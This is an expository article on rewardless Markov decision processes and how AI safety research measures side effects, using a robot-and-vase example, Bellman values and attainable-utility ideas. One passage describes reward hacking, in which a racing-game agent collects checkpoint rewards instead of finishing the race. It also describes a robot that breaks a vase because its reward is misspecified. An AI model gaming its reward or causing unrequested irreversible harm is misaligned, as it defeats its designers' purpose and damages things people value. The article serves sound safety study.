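# Rewardless Markov Decision Processes and the Measurement of Side Effects

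## The side-effect problem and the parts of a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose response may depend partly on chance. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions bring it the most reward. One part of the model specifies which situations can arise in the environment, what the agent can do in them, and what tends to follow. The other part, the reward function, assigns each situation a number, which defines what counts as doing well. A rewardless MDP has only the first part. AI safety researchers became interested in rewardless MDPs because designers easily get the reward function wrong, and that is when a measure of how much an agent disturbs its surroundings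 would be most useful.

### The vase and the omelette

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the robot walks into it. The reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks, so a robot that is working correctly will break it to save even a little time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case and concludes that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room would probably knock over a vase in its path.

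The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require. Telling the robot to change as little as possible would go too far, because some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows this by comparing the vase with a second example, in which the agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the agent can't make an omelette without doing it, whereas the robot can walk around the vase if it takes a little longer. A good criterion therefore has to permit breaking the eggs while still discouraging breaking the vase.

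A fixed rule has trouble protecting the vase while still allowing the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues consider the rule that an agent must never make its starting state unreachable. It protects the vase but also forbids the omelette, no matter how much reward the designer attaches to it. They prefer to subtract a penalty for impact from the task reward, so that a large enough gain can outweigh it. Some cases fall in between, where the side effect is unwelcome but comes with the task. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a robot that has to push a box over a rug may dirty the rug. The designer then has to weigh the task against keeping the rug clean.

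### Why a list of forbidden effects falls short

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can give the robot a negative reward for breaking it, but the room contains many other things the robot could harm. Amodei and colleagues give the examples of shorting out an electrical socket and damaging a wall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for safe behaviour, adds scratching furniture and colliding with people. Each item is easy to write down once somebody has thought of it, but thinking of them all is hard, and a new room needs a new list.

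Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call this a version of the frame problem, a puzzle known in logic-based AI since 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, it should still be blue. But the two rules establish only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour. Further rules are needed to say that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. M actions and N properties require almost M times N of these additional rules, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties would require nearly 100,000.

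The side-effect problem only partly resembles the frame problem in logic. The frame problem concerns facts that stay the same, and logicians have more or less solved it by assuming by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. The designer of an agent has to work out which of the changes that do happen are bad. The nearest thing to a default here is a remark by Amodei and colleagues that side effects are probably negative on average, since they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want. That is a reasonable starting point for a robot wandering through a furnished room, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes, such as breaking a vase, from acceptable ones, such as breaking eggs to cook them.

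The wider, philosophical form of the frame problem comes closer. It concerns how a reasoner could know which consequences of an action are relevant, given that relevance shifts with the purpose. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot's new ability to fill the cup matters if it is making tea, and the surface the cup was standing on matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. How much a side effect matters shifts in a similar way. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that knocking over a vase is acceptable in the course of saving a life, while knocking over an inhabited building is not. A list of forbidden effects would therefore also need a penalty for each entry, and the right penalty depends on what is at stake in the task.

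Amodei and colleagues nevertheless thought it was worth looking for a general solution instead of leaving the problem to each designer, because unwanted side effects are more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture.

### Which mistakes designers can correct

The vase is one case of reward misspecification, a gap between the task reward, which the designer gives the agent, and the true reward, which would fully express what the designer wants. The agent never sees the true reward, and the designer usually cannot write it down. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggest that a factory robot's true reward would be for something like assembling widgets without spilling the paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers. Their list ends with "etc.", and most of the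 difficulty lies in specifying the side effects it leaves unnamed.

Misspecification takes other forms too. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli describe an agent in a racing game that was rewarded for progress and kept collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race. This fits what Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking, where the reward function allows a clever solution that defeats its purpose. The robot in the vase example, by contrast, crosses the room as the designer intended, and the harm comes entirely from what the reward function leaves out.

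*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers how much it matters to leave the vase out of the reward if the designer can add it later. It treats specification as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out the best way to act under it and acts, and the designers look at the result and correct the reward for the next round. The aim is low regret over the whole game, where regret is the gap between what the agent achieved, measured by the correct reward, and the best it could have achieved. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place spoils part of one round, but if it wrecks expensive equipment, it spoils every later round as well, because correcting the reward doesn't repair the equipment.

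One of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environments isolates this difference. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, but a box blocks its way. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, so the agent can still move it back. An agent that considers only the reward takes the shortest route, even though the designer may later want the box elsewhere.

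The argument assumes that somebody notices the mistake and that the agent remains open to correction. Permanence also does not measure harm by itself. A scratch on a warehouse floor may last forever without mattering to anyone, and an injury can be serious even if it heals completely. But designers cannot undo an irreversible effect once they find the mistake, so irreversibility is the natural first thing to guard against when the reward is probably wrong in some way that nobody has spotted yet.

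### The parts of the model

An MDP gives these notions exact form.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$, from the set $S$ | A state describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail to fix the chances of what comes next. |
| Action | $a$, from the set $A$ | An action is one of the choices open to the agent at a step. |
| Transition function | $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | The transition function gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. |
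| Policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. |
| Reward function | $R(s)$ | The reward function gives the number that the agent collects for spending one step in state $s$. |
| Discount rate | $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1 | The discount rate is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. |
| Discounted return | $G$ | The discounted return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each reduced according to its delay. |

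The transition function depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is the Markov property, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov, and it means that the present state must include anything that will make a difference later. A robot at the far door with an intact vase behind it is therefore in a different state from a robot at the same door with a broken one. If the robot can stand in 20 places, the room has 40 states with one vase and 20,480 with ten.

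The reward function must assign a number to every state. A designer who forgets about the vase in effect assigns the same number to any two states that differ only in the vase, so a reward for crossing the room does not depend on whether the vase survives. The narrow form of the frame problem no longer arises, because the transition function is assumed to specify everything that an action changes and everything that it leaves alone. The open question is which numbers the states should get.

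For an agent that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the discounted return is

$$G = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \gamma^3 R(s_3) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. At $\gamma = 0$ only the present step counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as present ones. Discounting also keeps the total finite for an agent that collects 1 per step forever. Without it, the total would be infinite and useless for comparing policies.

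### Working out what a state is worth

The attainable value of a state, written $V^*_R(s)$, is the highest expected discounted return that any policy can secure from it. Computing it directly would mean checking every policy. The Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids this by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

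$$V^*_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_R(s')$$

For each action, the sum averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The maximum is the largest of these averages. The equation multiplies it by $\gamma$ and adds the reward for the present step. Each state has one such equation, and if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of states is finite, exactly one set of values satisfies them all.

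A small case needs no computer. Let state $g$ pay 1 per step, let every other state pay nothing, and let the agent be able to stay in $g$ as long as it likes. Staying is then the best it can do, and the state that follows $g$ is $g$ itself. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the equation becomes

$$V^*_R(g) = 1 + 0.9\,V^*_R(g)$$

Subtracting $0.9\,V^*_R(g)$ from both sides leaves $0.1\,V^*_R(g) = 1$, so the value is 10. Now take a state $h$ that pays nothing and lies one step from $g$. Moving to $g$ gives

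$$V^*_R(h) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

Waiting one step in $h$ before moving would give $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so moving immediately is best and the value of $h$ is 9. A state two steps from $g$ has value 8.1, a state three steps away has value 7.29, and a state with no route to $g$ has value 0.

The value of 9 depends on the convention that the agent collects the reward of the state it is in. In some textbooks, the agent instead collects a state's reward on arrival. Under that convention $h$ would also have a value of 10, because the first reward would come with the move.

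With these numbers, suppose that $g$ is the far side of the room, that the route through the vase takes two steps and that the way round takes three. The first route is worth 8.1 and the second 7.29, so an agent that maximises this reward breaks the vase for a gain of 0.81. It would do so for any positive gain, even 0.0001.

They also quantify the loss from irreversible actions. An agent in $h$ that wastes a step loses 0.9, since it gets 8.1 instead of 9, but it loses all 9 if it destroys its only route to $g$. The gap between these losses widens as the discount rate rises. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli set $\gamma$ to 0.996 by default in their gridworld experiments. At that rate, $g$ would be worth 250 and $h$ 249, but an agent in $h$ would still lose slightly less than 1 by wasting a step.

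All of these values depend on which state the designer gave a reward of 1. Moving that reward to another state could change every value, even though the room, the robot and the vase stay the same. The transition function records that a broken vase stays broken, but not whether that is bad. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* holds that an agent can avoid negative side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it relative to the importance of its objective. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli are more hopeful, and think an agent can often remain able to pursue the correct objective without knowing anything about it. If they are right, an agent must be able to avoid some side effects using the transition function alone, or with very little added to it. Can one measure an action's impact before specifying a reward?

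## What a rewardless MDP is

Taking the reward function out of an MDP leaves a rewardless MDP. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, define it by four parts:

$$\langle S, A, T, \gamma \rangle$$

A rewardless MDP has the states, actions, transition function and discount rate of an ordinary MDP, but no reward function. The sets of states and actions are finite. The agent can follow any deterministic stationary policy, which means it always takes the same action in a given state. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies. Policies that choose actions at random or change over time aren't needed to find an optimal policy, because every reward function on the states has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, as Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Policies Tend To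 Seek Power*.

The definition includes no starting state and no do-nothing action. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli add a do-nothing action only when they need one for an impact penalty.

### The vase world

The robot and the vase can be modelled as a rewardless MDP with five states. The example is invented, and its numbers follow from the definitions by simple arithmetic. The vase stands on the straight path between two doors, and the robot can be at the left door, the right door or on the detour around the vase.

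| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Robot at the left door, vase whole | Left, Detour, Right-broken |
| Detour | Robot on the way round, vase whole | Detour, Left, Right |
| Right | Robot at the right door, vase whole | Right, Detour |
| Right-broken | Robot at the right door, vase in pieces | Right-broken, Left-broken |
| Left-broken | Robot at the left door, vase in pieces | Left-broken, Right-broken |

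Every move always succeeds, the robot can always stay where it is, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Unlike in a real room, the robot can't break the vase on its way from right to left, and it can't be on the detour after the vase has broken because the example has no state for that.

Each of the five states has at most three choices, so three actions are enough, which gives $3^5 = 243$ policies. In the three states with only two choices, one action duplicates another. If we count policies that always lead to the same states as one, there are $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 72$.

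Without any reward, one can already work out which states the robot can reach and how many steps it needs:

| From | Left | Detour | Right | Right-broken | Left-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Detour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Right-broken | never | never | never | 0 | 1 |
| Left-broken | never | never | never | 1 | 0 |

The robot can reach all five states while the vase is whole but only two once it breaks, so the move from Left to Right-broken is irreversible. However, the table could be the same if the robot were breaking eggs for an omelette.

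### Counting discounted visits

The number of steps to a state leaves out how long the robot spends there. Turner, Smith and colleagues describe a policy more fully by its state visit distribution, which counts the visits to each state and discounts them by how late they come. For a robot that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, the count for state $x$ is

$$f^{\pi,s}(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = x)$$

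where $\Pr(s_t = x)$ is the probability that the robot is in $x$ after $t$ steps. Suppose it starts in Left, goes straight through the vase and stays at the right door. Its one visit to Left comes at once and counts 1. Its visits to Right-broken count $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$. From Left, the 72 policies produce only eight different sets of counts:

| What the robot does from Left | Left | Detour | Right | Right-broken | Left-broken |
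|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to Detour and stays | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paces between Left and Detour | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the detour to Right and stays | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to Detour, then paces between Detour and Right | 1 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase and stays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase, goes back and stays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
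| Breaks the vase, then paces between the doors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.26 |

Each row adds up to 10, because the robot has to be somewhere at every step and $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From Right-broken, the robot can choose from only three sets of counts. This is what Turner, Smith and colleagues mean when they say an agent has more options in one state than in another.

When outcomes are random, the counts are averages. If the vase had an even chance of surviving when the robot went through, the 9 visits to Right-broken would become an average of 4.5 there and 4.5 in Right.

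One can add a reward function afterwards. A policy's discounted return is then the sum, over all states, of each state's count times its reward. The return therefore depends on the policy only through the counts.

### From imitating experts to measuring impact

Researchers first removed the reward function because they wanted to infer it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) is an early treatment of how to recover a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng then wrote MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function. Their version has the four parts above and a probability distribution for the starting state. Their main example is highway driving, where a driver balances keeping a safe distance, avoiding pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed and many other goals. Abbeel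 and Ng could drive competently but did not trust themselves to write down the right weights for these goals, so they proposed learning from an expert's demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another one. They add up each feature over time with the usual discounting. Given these totals, which they call feature expectations, the weights determine what a policy is worth:

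$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $\mu(\pi)$ is the list of expected totals. If every state has its own feature, the totals are the visit counts. If a learner's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its return differs from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ for any weights whose overall length is at most 1, including the unknown correct ones.

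The algorithm repeatedly guesses a reward. Each time, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops once the margin is at most $\varepsilon$, at which point some mixture of the collected policies has totals close enough to the expert's. The final weights may still be wrong. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee depends on matching the totals, not on recovering the reward.

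Recovering the reward is harder because behaviour does not uniquely determine it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, point out that multiple reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, and that these functions may require different policies in a new environment. This ambiguity arises even in the easier case, where the expert acts well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the person observed acts rationally. Their environment, written MDP/R, has states, actions, transitions and a fixed starting state, and they consider a space of candidate reward functions. A person has one of these rewards and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy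 from that reward. Someone who always takes the detour may care about the vase, or may want it broken and plan badly.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are degenerate, such as one in which the person has zero reward everywhere and follows the observed policy regardless. They call parts of this argument only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. Even without this argument, complete knowledge of the room and of somebody's behaviour in it leaves the reward undetermined unless one adds assumptions about how the person plans or what they want.

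Work on side effects instead uses the MDP/R to measure impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes several such measures, some of which use many reward functions side by side without trying to find the correct one.

### Zero rewards and hidden rewards

An MDP without a reward function is different from one whose reward is zero in every state. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns 0 and is therefore optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. A constant reward of 3 also makes every policy optimal, since every policy in the vase world then earns 30. In a rewardless MDP, no policy is optimal or suboptimal, because the definition of "optimal" requires a reward function. A program that replaced the missing rewards with zeros would compute a loss of exactly 0 for breaking the vase, which could be mistaken for a finding that the vase doesn't matter when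 nobody has yet considered whether it does.

A rewardless MDP also differs from a model with a hidden reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli study an assistance game, in which a human knows the true reward and reveals it to an artificial assistant at a random later time. The model contains the true reward from the beginning, together with a probability distribution over possible rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every step on which the vase is whole. A robot that starts in Left and never breaks the vase gets 10, and one that breaks it immediately gets 1. Breaking the vase immediately is then a mistake that loses 9, even if the robot cannot know it. The distribution also lets the robot average over possible rewards before it learns the true one. A rewardless MDP contains neither a true reward nor a distribution, so anyone who wants to speak of mistakes or averages has to add one or the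 other.

A controlled Markov process is much closer to a rewardless MDP. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it as an MDP without a specified reward function or discount factor, so adding a discount rate makes it a rewardless MDP in Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's sense. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) uses the term "world model" for a similar object, in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state.

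### Exploring before the reward arrives

The transition function is part of the definition of a rewardless MDP, but a real agent may have to learn it. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) ask how much experience this takes if the agent must be ready for any reward. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps and receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must use its records, without acting further, to compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

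Exploring at random can fail, because a random walk may take exponentially long to reach distant states. Jin and colleagues instead give the agent a series of artificial rewards. Each reward is 1 for being in one particular state at one particular step and 0 otherwise, and an existing learning algorithm finds policies that get there. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records what happens. It uses the records to estimate the transition probabilities, which let it plan for any reward. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they hardly affect any policy's total reward.

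With $S$ now standing for the number of states and $A$ for the number of actions, the method needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can get by with fewer than about $S^2 A H^2 / \varepsilon^2$. For a single reward known in advance, about $S A H^2 / \varepsilon^2$ is enough. Comparing the last two figures, being ready for every reward costs $S$ times as much. That is a factor of 5 in the vase world, but it is 20,480 in a room with 20 positions and ten vases.

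Later algorithms need less exploration. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the series of artificial rewards and directly reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. The bounds for arbitrary rewards still contain the extra factor of $S$, but it largely disappears if the agent only has to prepare for a finite list of rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method for $N$ reward functions in which the amount of exploration grows with $S \log N$ instead of $S^2$. This is encouraging for impact measures, which in practice use a finite list.

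In all this work, the agent eventually receives a reward function, and its success depends on how well it then performs. But an impact measure has to produce a value even if the agent never receives the correct reward function.

### Is the discount rate a preference?

The discount rate $\gamma$ seems out of place in a model that is supposed to leave preferences out. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the usual description, that it determines the present value of future rewards, and how much less a later reward is worth seems to depend on what somebody wants. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) also mentions a purely computational view, in which $\gamma$ is there mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

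The discount rate can also describe a fact about the world. Suppose that after every step there is a 10% chance that somebody switches the robot off for good. The chance that it is still running after $t$ steps is $0.9^t$, so the visit counts discounted at 0.9 are the average numbers of steps it will spend in each state. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove a related result for their assistance game. If the human has a fixed probability $p$ of revealing the true reward at each step, the assistant can find its best policy for the time before that by solving an ordinary MDP with discount rate $(1-p)\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.81 only because the human may reveal the reward, not because the assistant is more impatient.

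Changing $\gamma$ in the vase world changes the visit counts but not the table of steps, since the detour to Right takes two steps at any discount rate. Breaking the vase and staying gives a count on Right-broken of 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0$, only the present state contributes to the visit counts, so the eight rows for Left become identical.

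The discount rate can change which policy is best, even when the room and the reward of every state stay the same. If the candidate reward is 1 in Left, 1.05 in Right and 0 elsewhere, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ staying in Left earns 10, while taking the detour and staying in Right earns $1 + 8.1 \times 1.05 \approx 9.5$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in Left earns 100 and the detour earns about 103.9.

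Definitions in the literature differ on whether to include it:

| Source | Name | Is the discount rate part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | MDP\R | Yes |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | MDP/R | No, and their results hold with or without discounting |
| Turner, Smith and colleagues | Rewardless MDP | No, they treat it as a variable between 0 and 1 |
| Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli | Rewardless MDP | Yes |
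| Naiff and Goel | MDP/R | In some places |
| *General agents contain world models* | Controlled Markov process | No |

A designer should treat $\gamma$ as a preference about timing that all the candidate rewards share, which is the safest choice unless it can be derived from something like a known chance of shutdown. It affects how much a delay matters compared with a permanent loss, though it doesn't favour the vase over the pieces. Anyone who measures impact at one discount rate should therefore check whether the conclusion holds at others.

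### What the choice of states leaves out

Choosing the states also involves a judgement about what matters. Naiff and Goel observe that any action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the level of atoms, most of them insignificant. A usable model has to ignore nearly all of these changes, and whoever builds it decides which ones to ignore.

The Markov property limits this freedom only a little, by requiring the states to include whatever affects what happens later. The designer can't leave the vase out of the vase world, because the robot can go straight back from the right door only if the vase has broken. But if the robot could cross the room directly in either direction, whether or not the vase was broken, the designer could drop the vase, keep the states Left, Detour and Right, and still satisfy the Markov property. Breaking the vase would then appear as an ordinary step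 from Left to Right, which the robot could undo with one step back. No reward function on those three states could penalise the breakage, because the robot would arrive in the same state whether the vase was whole or broken.

Features raise the same problem. Suppose the only feature in Abbeel and Ng's method is whether the robot is at the right door. An expert who takes the detour has a feature total of 8.1, and so does a robot that waits one step in Left and then goes through the vase, so the robot matches the expert exactly. Abbeel and Ng allow for a true reward that their features don't fully capture, but the guarantee then weakens as the missing part grows. Here the missing part includes everything to do with the vase.

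Including more detail in the states isn't always safer. If every step leaves a faint scuff on the floor and the states record each scuff, the robot can never return to an earlier state, so crossing the room becomes as irreversible as breaking the vase. The designer therefore needs some idea of what might matter to somebody before defining the states. This still takes much less judgment than writing a reward function, because the designer has to include the vase but doesn't have to decide whether breaking it is bad or how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid breaking it.

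## Why value is defined separately for each candidate reward

A state has a value only relative to a reward. The robot can reach all five states of the vase world from Left and only two from Right-broken, which makes Left seem better, but Right-broken is better for someone who needs the vase in pieces, perhaps to make a mosaic. If each step in Right-broken earns a reward of 1 and every other state earns 0, a robot that starts there collects a discounted total of 10, while a robot that starts in Left arrives one step late and collects 9. The two judgements assume the same room and discount rate and differ only in the reward.

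### Visits times rewards

Written with the reward as a subscript, the value of a policy is the sum of its visit counts times the rewards:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s) = \sum_x f^{\pi,s}(x)\,R(x)$$

The subscript $R$ is needed because changing the reward changes the value even if the robot behaves the same way. Suppose each step at the right door is worth 1 and each step with a whole vase is worth an extra $w$. From Left, taking the detour to Right and staying there is worth $10w + 8.1$, and going through the vase and staying is worth $w + 9$. The robot should take the detour if $w$ is above 0.1 and break the vase if it is below 0.1, although each route's visit counts are the same whatever $w$ is.

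The attainable value is the largest of these sums over all policies:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

The Q-function gives the attainable value on the condition that the agent first takes action $a$:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*_R(s')$$

The highest Q-value in a state equals the attainable value of that state. Many textbooks drop the reward subscript, which is fine when there is only one reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli keep it because their impact penalty compares Q-functions for a set of rewards that the agent isn't pursuing.

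In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) contrasts two ways of looking at an MDP. In the usual approach, we take the reward function as given and work out how to act. In the other, we start with the visit counts that the environment makes possible and treat a reward function, together with a discount rate, as just one way of ranking the policies. Turner thinks this "dual" view deserves more attention than it gets.

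Some visit counts never matter for attainable value. Of the eight sets of counts available from Left, three involve pacing between two states, and pacing is never strictly better than settling in one of them. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, calls such options dominated. He compares them to taking half chocolate and half bananas, which is never strictly best for someone who assigns a fixed value to each. The other five sets of counts each belong to a policy that goes straight to one state and stays there. Writing $r_L, r_D, r_R, r_{RB}$ and $r_{LB}$ for the rewards of the five states, the attainable value of Left is the largest of

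$$10r_L,\quad r_L + 9r_D,\quad r_L + 0.9r_D + 8.1r_R,\quad r_L + 9r_{RB},\quad r_L + 0.9r_{RB} + 8.1r_{LB}$$

Which one is largest depends entirely on the five rewards.

One might still hope that the layout of the room rules out some rankings of the states. It doesn't. For any list of five numbers, there is a reward function that makes them the attainable values, and rearranging the Bellman equation gives it directly:

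$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

For example, if the values of Left, Detour, Right, Right-broken and Left-broken are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rewards are −2.6, −0.7, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.5, and both broken states are worth more than any state with a whole vase. A reward function exists for every other order too. Turner also proves that two different reward functions never give the same attainable values in every state, so each complete list of values belongs to exactly one reward function. Anyone who ranks all the states by numerical value has therefore chosen a reward function, even if unintentionally.

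### Attainable values in the vase world

The simplest candidate rewards are the state-indicator rewards, which give a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. Since the robot can stay wherever it is, the attainable value is $10 \times 0.9^d$ if the rewarded state is $d$ steps away, and 0 if the robot can't reach it.

| Robot starts in | Pays in Left | Pays in Detour | Pays in Right | Pays in Right-broken | Pays in Left-broken |
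|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Detour | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Right | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| Right-broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Left-broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The largest number in each column belongs to the rewarded state. Turner proves that in every finite MDP, an agent can get more discounted visits to a state by starting there than by starting anywhere else. So no state can be at least as good as another for every reward. Right-broken, for example, is far worse than Left in three columns but slightly better in the other two.

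Adding up the rows requires choosing how much weight to give each reward, so the total is not a neutral measure. When all five rewards have equal weight, Left scores 44.2 and Right-broken scores 19. If the two rewards for broken states each counted more than about 14 times as much as each of the others, Right-broken would score higher. An average over rewards, such as POWER, depends on the distribution of rewards in the same way.

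The Q-values in Left show what each of the robot's three choices does to its prospects:

| First move from Left | Pays in Left | Pays in Detour | Pays in Right | Pays in Right-broken | Pays in Left-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Go to Detour | 9.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |

Every action is best for at least one reward and worse than another action for some other reward, so every action has an opportunity cost. This means that, compared with another available action, it leaves the agent better able to earn one reward and less able to earn another.

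Opportunity cost exists in an environment exactly when the agent can choose between different sets of visit counts from some state. If there is no such state, the agent has nothing to give up. Otherwise, some state has two actions with different consequences. If one action leads to state $x$ and the other to state $y$, a reward for reaching $x$ makes the first action better, and a reward for reaching $y$ makes the second better. The argument also works when outcomes are random. Any list of values is attainable under some reward, so one reward gives high values to the outcomes that the first action makes more likely, and another gives high values to those that the second makes more likely.

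A robot with any real choice therefore can't keep every reward as attainable as possible. Even the harmless step to Detour reduces its attainable value by 0.9 if the reward is given in Left. A rule against all such losses would forbid every move in the second table, including staying put. Breaking the vase differs in the size of the loss, which is 9 out of 10 for the same reward.

### Adding and rescaling rewards

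For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. If a robot follows the same route whatever it is paid for, its value for the sum of two rewards is the sum of its values for each:

$$V^{\pi}_{R_1+R_2}(s) = V^{\pi}_{R_1}(s) + V^{\pi}_{R_2}(s)$$

Attainable value doesn't add up like this, because the best policy may differ between the rewards. From Left, the robot can get 8.1 from the reward that pays in Right and 9 from the reward that pays in Right-broken. If it receives both rewards together, it can get only 9, since it can't have the vase whole and broken at once. In general,

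$$V^*_{R_1+R_2}(s) \le V^*_{R_1}(s) + V^*_{R_2}(s)$$

Turner credits this inequality to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos. Since doubling a reward doubles its attainable value, the inequality implies that attainable value is convex in the reward, meaning that the attainable value of a mixture of rewards is at most the same mixture of their attainable values. The word "concave" in the dissertation's corollary about this is a mistake, because the largest of several linear functions is convex.

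In practice, convexity means that the robot can't expect to do worse by learning its reward before it moves. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be Right or Right-broken. If the robot learns which before it moves, its expected value is $(8.1 + 9)/2 = 8.55$. If it never learns, the best it can do is maximise the average of the two rewards, which gives it 4.5. Turner calls the difference, 4.05, the value of reward information and proves that it is never negative.

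Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number. Adding a constant $b$ to the reward of every state adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, or $10b$ in the vase world. Neither change affects which policy is best, but both change the values. If one designer sets the reward at 1 per step in Right and another sets it at 60, the attainable values from Left are 8.1 and 486. Both designers want the same behaviour, but the loss from breaking the vase is 60 times as large on the second designer's scale. A loss of 486 for one reward is therefore not necessarily worse than a loss of 8.1 for another.

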